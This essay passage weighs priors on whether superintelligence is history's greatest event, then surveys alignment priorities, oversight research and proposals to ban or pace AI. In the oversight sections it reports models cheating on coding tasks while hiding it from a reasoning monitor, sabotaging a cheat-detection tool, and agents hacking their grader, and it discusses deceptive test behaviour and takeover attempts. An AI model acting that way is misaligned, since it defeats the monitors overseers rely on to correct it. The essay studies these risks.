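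If we compare superintelligence with language, writing, print, experimental science and computing, n is 6 and a Bayes factor of 5 is enough. Two independent trials of the ordinary kind would provide it, since each gives a factor of 3 and together they give 9. If we instead count the centuries since *Homo sapiens* appeared, about 300,000 years ago, n is about 3,000. That would take eight such trials, because seven give a factor of only 2,187.

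| Comparison | Prior chance | Bayes factor needed for even odds | Chance after evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six revolutions in thought | 1 in 6 | 5 | 95% |
| Centuries of the human past | 1 in 3,000 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 centuries, mostly future (MacAskill, 2019) | 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| The top million among 100 trillion people (MacAskill, 2020) | 1 in 100 million | about 100 million | 0.0001% |

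Evidence of the same strength makes the claim very likely in the first row and very unlikely in the last. MacAskill suggested in a 2019 post that the evidence should multiply the odds by about 100 at most. He guessed that even if ours were an ordinary century, it would have at least a 1 per cent chance of looking like the hinge of history, as the Reformation or the start of the industrial revolution might have looked to people at the time. Overall, he put the probability of the hinge claim between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he called these figures made up and unstable.

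Neither of the first two comparisons is neutral. The five earlier revolutions are on the list because people judge them great, and superintelligence is there because people expect it to rival them. A prior of 1 in 6 therefore already includes a good deal of evidence. The prior also depends on how one divides up the past. Counting logic, mathematical notation and the university separately makes it 1 in 9.

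Counting centuries has the opposite fault. It gives a century in which somebody builds a machine smarter than humanity the same chance of containing the greatest event as a Stone Age century in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody invented anything. That is a fair starting point for someone who has heard only that the greatest event is happening now, but the list of revolutions is a better one for someone who has also heard what the event is.

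Both counts also leave out the future, which is part of the history of thought. If 94 more revolutions followed, with all 100 in random order, the chance would fall from 1 in 6 to 1 in 100.

### Ord's prior

The philosopher Toby Ord challenged the prior in a comment on the 2019 post. He thinks a century's chance of being the decisive one should fall the further it lies in the future, because no later century can be decisive if humanity dies out or some group permanently fixes the world's values.

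Ord used Laplace's rule of succession as an illustration. If people start with no idea how likely an event is, and it then fails to happen in n periods, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next period at 1/(n + 2). Ord counts about 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, which makes the chance for this century 1 in 2,002, or half that on the version of the rule he prefers. But he would rather measure history in lives than in years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history. That raises the chance to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on his preferred version. A Bayes factor of 2 to 4 would raise either figure to 10 per cent.

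MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under it, the first person would have had to put their chance of being the strongest person ever at 50 per cent, even knowing that billions would follow. If there were only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, when they should add up to one because one of the three must be the most influential. The answer also changes if one starts counting from the first mammals or from the first computers.

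Ord said he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known. He meant it for events that prevent later ones, or for cases where nobody has much idea how many people there will be. He also admitted that, measured in centuries, the rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened by now. He said this "reflects poorly on the prior" without quite ruling it out.

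Distinguishing firsts from records resolves part of the disagreement. Another commenter compared the first year in which anyone is named Steve with the year that has the most Steves. The arrival of the first superintelligence is a first, so something like Ord's rule is reasonable for guessing its date. The greatest event in the history of thought is a record, which a later event could break, so MacAskill's way of counting fits it better.

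### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022), later published in the journal *Analysis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that MacAskill addressed a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will follow us, so anyone who knew it was true would know that humanity was safe for a very long time.

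Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is vast, which makes the prior far higher. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/N over the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people when he wrote, is the last. N is then 7,700, and this possibility alone adds 0.1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior. That is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion.

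The mathematics is right, but it gives only a little support to the claim about thought. The whole increase in the prior comes from futures in which people soon die out, where those alive now rank high only because they have so few successors. If a superintelligence instead begins a long age of discovery, the prior is as low as before.

Mogensen also criticises MacAskill's second argument, that influence has grown with knowledge and will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more good by leaving money to us than by trying to improve the distant future. People in later centuries may see us the same way. But this argument implies that we are the most influential people so far, which should be very improbable according to MacAskill's first argument. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior chance of being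 among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000.

It is also odd that influence should grow at all, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round. MacAskill gets this result by leaving out whatever people achieve through investment, and Mogensen complains that he never makes clear what counts as investment. Recruiting more altruists counts, but changing a society's values for centuries apparently does not. The argument from knowledge has even less force against an event's significance, because an event can transform thought even if nobody alive at the time understands it.

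### Karnofsky on unusual times

Karnofsky writes that he doubted his own thesis for years because it seemed too wild that we should live at such a special time. He changed his mind partly because the alternatives seemed wild too, as he argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He thinks this century's technology could let civilisation begin to spread through the galaxy. A more conservative person might expect that to take 100,000 years, but the difference is less than a pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's history, so this view also places us among the very first people in an immensely long history. A sceptic can say that the expansion will never happen, perhaps because it is impossible or because humanity will destroy itself first. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of such outcomes above 50 per cent, but he thinks it would take wild confidence to be nearly certain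 of them. He finds it strange, on any view, that the galaxy looks empty when crossing it looks feasible.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks that only believers in superintelligence make our time special. But a pixel that covers 100,000 years contains a thousand centuries, and the argument doesn't favour ours over the rest. Karnofsky does this sum himself in a later essay on the burden of proof, *Forecasting transformative AI*. If the expansion starts at some point in the next thousand centuries, the chance that any given century is the most important one for its launch is about 1 in 1,000. His own estimate for this century is 15 to 30 per cent, and he says that this leaves a gap of about a hundredfold for other evidence to close. (In terms of odds, the Bayes factor would have to be between about 180 and 430.)

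His argument from automated research is meant to close much of that gap, and economic history may help. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and he thinks it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than about 80 centuries. MacAskill considers fast growth the best argument against his own view. He calculates that at only 2 per cent growth a year, the economy after 10,000 years would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. Growth like today's can therefore last only a short time, and the most influential people may well live during it. MacAskill replies that this period could still last for thousands of years, and that the argument gives no reason to pick the people alive now over others in the period.

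### How near and how great

All these arguments concern when the greatest event happens. They do not show that superintelligence would be a lesser event if it came. Someone could be 90 per cent sure that superintelligence would be the most significant event in the history of thought, and also accept MacAskill's view that the greatest event has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century. That person should conclude that, if superintelligence is the greatest event, it has at most a 1 in 900 chance of arriving this century.

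The low prior counts against the event's greatness only for people who are already confident that it is near. MacAskill uses the prior against Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story, in which people will soon build a superintelligence whose goals settle everything that happens afterwards. He argues that anyone who can't believe we live at the decisive moment has to reject this story, but they could reject only the date and still believe that a superintelligence would be decisive whenever it came.

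A machine would add as much to thought in the year 7030 as in 2030 if it made the same discoveries and people had not made them in the meantime. The improbability of the greatest event happening so close to our own time is therefore at best indirect evidence about how much the machine would add.

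## What each view implies for work on alignment

When a superintelligence arrives makes little difference to what it would add to thought, but it matters a lot to people deciding what to work on now. People who work on alignment try to meet Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to control, by finding ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. How urgent that work is, and what kind would help, depends on how fast such a machine would take over inquiry and how well people could follow what it did.

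### Two readers and one budget

The case for working on a problem depends on how likely the problem is to arise, how much is at stake, how much the outcome would change with more work, how much work people already do, and how much time is left. The case can be strong on all of these counts even if the event would not be the greatest in the history of thought.

The strongest view, as defined here, is that machines would take over inquiry within a few years of matching human researchers, and that nobody could correct a misaligned one afterwards. The figures in the following example are invented. One reader gives this view a probability of 10 per cent and another gives it 60. If the view is right, 10,000 units of value are at stake and each doubling of alignment work lowers the chance of losing them by one percentage point, so a doubling is worth 100 units. For simplicity, a doubling is worth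 nothing if the view is wrong. Each doubling of work on ordinary defences, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattack, is worth 20 units whichever view is right.

| | Reader at 10% | Reader at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of doubling alignment work | 10 | 60 |
| Value of doubling ordinary defences | 20 | 20 |
| Better choice if only one can double | defences | alignment |
| Best share of a joint budget for alignment | 33% | 75% |

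The last row divides each reader's budget in proportion to the gain from doubling the spending on each option, which is the best split if every doubling brings the same gain. The first reader divides the budget 10 to 20, so a third goes to alignment, and the second divides it 60 to 20, so three quarters does. Their credences differ sixfold, but their spending on alignment differs only 2.25-fold. Neither reader's choice in the third row would change if the stakes were a fifth lower.

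The value of alignment work also depends on more than credence in the strongest view. If the first reader thought that doubling the amount of work would lower the chance of disaster by six percentage points instead of one, alignment work would be worth as much to them as to the second reader. Counting in doublings allows for how much work people already do, since 100 new researchers double a field of 100 but hardly change a field of 10,000. Timing matters because the machine may arrive before a project is finished. If it has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, a one-year project has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first, and a five-year project only about 33 per cent.

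Experts' estimates cover a similar range. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%" if companies race without restraint. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams. These are guesses about different events, and Tegmark's depends on a condition, so averaging them would make little sense.

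### No second attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the strongest view with very high confidence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, so the aims that produce the good behaviour may not be the ones the engineers wanted. The engineers can notice a problem and retrain the system while it is weak, but not once it can kill them or resist retraining.

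The book's online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* calls these two periods Before and After. Alignment that engineers achieve Before has to hold After, but no number of experiments on weaker systems can thoroughly test whether it will.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million, to illustrate the danger. Its controllers lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into the feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had tested the parts on Earth, but they could not rehearse the whole journey.

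Other first attempts have succeeded. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first try, after an earlier crew had rehearsed everything except roughly the last 15 kilometres of the descent. Success on a first attempt therefore depends heavily on how closely the last rehearsal matches the real thing. But a machine with hidden aims might behave well in tests so that it gets deployed, a risk that NASA did not face with a lunar module. NASA could also send another probe to Mars after a failure, while there may be no second attempt with such a machine.

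A weaker machine might give people a warning by trying to take over and failing. In a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one contributor grants that a machine with a 10 per cent chance of success might try anyway, because it expects a stronger rival later. The contributor adds that a machine with a 95 per cent chance would still be in a significantly new situation. That seems right, but a failed attempt could persuade people to stop before anyone built the stronger machine.

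Lawfare replies that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects to the quality of the evidence. The objection has some force, because anyone who accepts the argument about Before and After will give little weight to good behaviour in today's systems but can still count bad behaviour as support. But the same would be true of any danger that appears only above some threshold, so although the argument is hard to test, that doesn't show it is wrong.

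Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that alignment researchers will be ready in time, so they want everyone to stop developing more advanced AI, rather than mainly hire more researchers. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In terms of the example, they think the stakes are enormous and the probability is very high, but that doubling technical work would achieve little. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion would expect more time between Before and After, and might find alignment research more worthwhile than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

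### Learning from failures

If experiments, products and institutions slow AI down, people have time to make mistakes and correct them. Cotra and Narayanan discuss this for self-driving cars and agents that book travel in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to test such systems in the real world to learn from their failures. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the faults. Both delays let people find faults before everybody depends on the technology.

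Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on this kind of learning. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend reducing uncertainty as a goal of policy in its own right, and resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. They sort measures for resilience into four kinds:

- protecting society's institutions, such as a free press and fair elections
- building the technical and political capacity that effective defences will need
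- doing things that help however AI develops
- taking steps that make sense if AI stays under human control

Their opponents favour nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. A chokepoint that stops 95 per cent of attacks lets one in 20 through. If ten separate defences each stop only half the attacks that reach them, about one in 1,000 gets past all ten.

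That calculation assumes the defences fail independently. A machine that found a flaw in software they all used could get past them all at once. Resilience therefore protects much better against many ordinary attackers than against one superintelligence, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts that such a machine will exist.

In Downes's summary, Kapoor's other reasons for avoiding extraordinary intervention are that it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The main objection to resilience is that it requires action and money from far more people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warn that those that don't may have to resort to harsher, less effective measures.

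One can also accept Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice but reject their reasons for it. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. It still suggests that their advice may be correct, because if AI is not normal, slowing down defences while adversaries improve their attacks is especially dangerous.

### Checking work that nobody can follow

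People accepted the Riemann proof before they understood it because a small program could check every step. Wang expects AI to speed up nearly every field "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). Most of those fields have no program that can check the work. If he is right, a large part of alignment is scalable oversight, which means finding ways for weaker judges to supervise stronger workers.

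In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues tried to measure how well weaker language models can supervise stronger ones in four games. In one, two models argued for opposite answers in front of a judge. In another, the supervisor had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in some code. They estimated that the best chain of supervisors, facing a system 400 Elo points stronger (odds of about ten to one), would succeed in 52 per cent of cases in the debating game but only 10 per cent in the hidden-flaw game. These results come from games and are extrapolated beyond the models tested, but they suggest that the success of oversight depends heavily on the task.

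A supervisor can do better by reading the stronger system's reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a weaker model caught a stronger one cheating on coding tasks far more often when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained the stronger model to avoid thoughts about cheating. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who train a model against a monitor can therefore make the monitor ineffective.

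Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to hack the "grader" meant to evaluate them. A high score from that grader would therefore have been poor evidence of good behaviour.

One response is to have AI do the alignment research. By August 2026 Anthropic was working on AI agents for this purpose, called automated alignment researchers. If they work well, doubling the amount of alignment research would cost little, and the effort could grow along with the systems it is meant to control. But people would still have to check the results, and a misaligned agent would have a motive to produce false ones.

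In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced an example of this problem. They taught a model some ways of cheating, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of cases. They had designed the experiment to encourage cheating, so this figure is not an estimate of how an ordinary model behaves. But if 12 per cent of a thousand contributions to alignment research contained sabotage and reviewers caught nine in ten of those, about twelve would still get through. Automation therefore helps most with the parts of alignment that people can test easily.

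### Philosophy with a deadline

Some parts of alignment are hard to test because they are philosophical. Before engineers can give a machine good aims, someone has to say what makes an aim good and how the machine should act when people disagree. Bostrom called this "philosophy with a deadline" in his 2014 book, because the answers are useful only if they come before the machine is built.

Bostrom thought that most philosophy outside work on alignment, and much of mathematics, could wait. Like MacAskill and colleagues, he judged a discovery by how much sooner people have it, so someone who proves a theorem five years before a superintelligence would have proved it deserves credit for only those five years. He repeated a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for young mathematicians, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. He suggested working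 for now to make sure that we have more competent successors, and leaving the eternal questions to them.

The advice depends on the successors being good at philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about this since the 2000s, points out that nobody can say what people are doing when they do philosophy well. There is no agreed method to program into a machine, and no quick test to train it with. If machines learn best where results are easy to check, as Yudkowsky says, they might improve more slowly at philosophy than at any other subject. They could give people new powers, and new arguments for using those powers, long before they could help anyone judge the arguments.

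Dai might be too pessimistic. Language models have been trained on most of what philosophers have written, and can already spot a bad argument as well as many students. But a model that had learned to please its readers would also seem good at philosophy, and philosophers disagree too much to grade its answers. Anyone who shares Dai's worry has a reason to work on some of philosophy's eternal questions now, against Bostrom's advice, or to make sure important decisions can wait until people know whom to trust.

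### Keeping questions open

Ord proposed something of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020). He argued that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction, and then spend as long as it needs on a "long reflection" about what future would be best, before doing anything it can't undo. Most people would carry on with their lives while the debate took place.

MacAskill defends a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries mainly that some group will make its values permanent across the world, perhaps by building them into machines that can run indefinitely and copy themselves exactly. A machine perfectly aligned with an educated European of 1600 would have gone on persecuting people for witchcraft forever. People today have no good reason to think they are the first generation without moral errors that serious.

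Hanson objected in 2021 that the long reflection would require something close to a world government to stop everybody from taking irreversible steps, and that this might be a worse danger than the one it was meant to prevent. He also argued that people learn what they value largely by trying things, and would learn much less by debating in a world that had stopped changing. MacAskill acknowledges part of this difficulty, since he thinks people may have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech and free movement, to prevent anyone from locking in values. He doubts that a full long reflection is likely and would settle for a world that keeps exploring moral ideas.

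A superintelligence could lock in which questions get researched, as well as which values prevail. If it did most of the world's research, it would also choose most of the topics, perhaps by following the interests of whoever trained it. Galileo and Darwin annoyed people partly by asking questions those people considered settled. A machine that pursued only the questions its users already cared about would be well aligned by the usual definition, but it could still narrow the range of research.

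### What alignment would leave unsolved

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an intelligence explosion would bring many problems besides misalignment. New weapons might become cheap. Someone would have to decide who may claim resources in space and whether digital minds have rights. They think many questions can reasonably wait until a superintelligence can help, but some decisions will come earlier, and others depend on who holds power when it arrives.

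Alignment might even make the problem of power worse. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but perfectly obedient machines would never refuse. In a post quoted by CBS News, Kokotajlo wrote that if AI companies did succeed in controlling superintelligence, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thinks power is the only real danger. According to Common Dreams, she wrote that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving and that people should worry about "technofascists".

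These disagreements lead to different priorities:

| If this view is right | The most useful work | What could make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over inquiry quickly and nobody can undo a failure | Alignment that holds without a full test, or a halt until someone has it | The machine arrives first |
| Experiments and institutions slow AI's effects | Resilience, and studying failures | The first serious failure is final |
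| Results outrun human understanding | Checkable proofs, monitors and clear explanations | Stronger systems learn to fool the checkers |
| Machines stay poor at philosophy | Judging philosophical work better, and delaying irreversible choices | Competition forces the choices anyway |
| A few people control obedient machines | Limits on who can command them and for what | Those few people write the limits |

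### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its supporters included Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It has more than 71,000 signatures.

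The ban in the statement is conditional, so someone could sign it and still badly want a superintelligence eventually. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further by outlawing superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

A company could violate a ban on superintelligence alone by accident and find out afterwards, because nobody knows in advance exactly which training run would produce a superintelligence. The temporary pause in the bill would help prevent this, but it would also stop much AI development that is nowhere near superintelligence.

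### Proposals to pace development

In the September essay, Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

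In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei turned this into five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally. Regulators could block models they found too dangerous, and every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also hold back a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei gave no figures for these thresholds.

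The waiting period would matter more as development got faster. If developing a new generation takes six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days makes each cycle 33 to 50 per cent longer. If AI cuts development time to one month, the same wait makes each cycle three to four times as long. Even if development took no time, a 60-day wait would limit progress to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four.

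Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days between generations, which would allow up to 26 a year, though Amodei said the wait could grow. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

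Many critics think this doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't yet tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one might only give companies "a stamp of approval" for carrying on. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. He noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have restricted the government's power to block models.

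Others doubt that an AI company should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that racing for profit is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Outside evaluators could reduce the need for trust if they saw everything. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies are right to let evaluators in, but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

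Wang's post of 22 November is harder to classify. He wrote that people could hardly control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and he criticised the "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only question left. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added a day later that "this path is not inevitable" and praised his employer for delaying a model and for calling on companies to spend most of their computing power on customers. But the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Notizie.it's *Meta AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown.

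### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown mainly argue that a rival would win and that people would wait longer for the benefits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) traces the first argument to what it calls the dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever builds superintelligence first could easily disarm everyone else, so a country that slows down risks everything. People who expect extinction agree about how powerful the machine would be but think nobody would control it, so there would be no winner. A very high estimate of the machine's importance can therefore support either a race or a ban, depending on whether people think its builders could control it.

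Governments have so far leaned towards racing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The United States has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, but he still wants to keep advanced chips out of China and regards a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

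The argument about benefits depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose a superintelligence would bring steady benefits for T years, and a disaster would destroy them all. A year's delay loses about 1/T of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than roughly 1/T. If T is 1,000, the delay has to lower the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who counts only people now alive might set T at 50, which raises the threshold to two percentage points.

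At Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent, a one-year delay that removed a quarter of the danger would pass both tests. If the danger were only 1 per cent, no delay could reduce it by two percentage points, so anyone using the shorter period should oppose waiting. On the longer period, a one-year delay that removed a quarter of the danger would still be worth it. If a careless rival carried on at full speed, though, the delay might not lower the danger at all.
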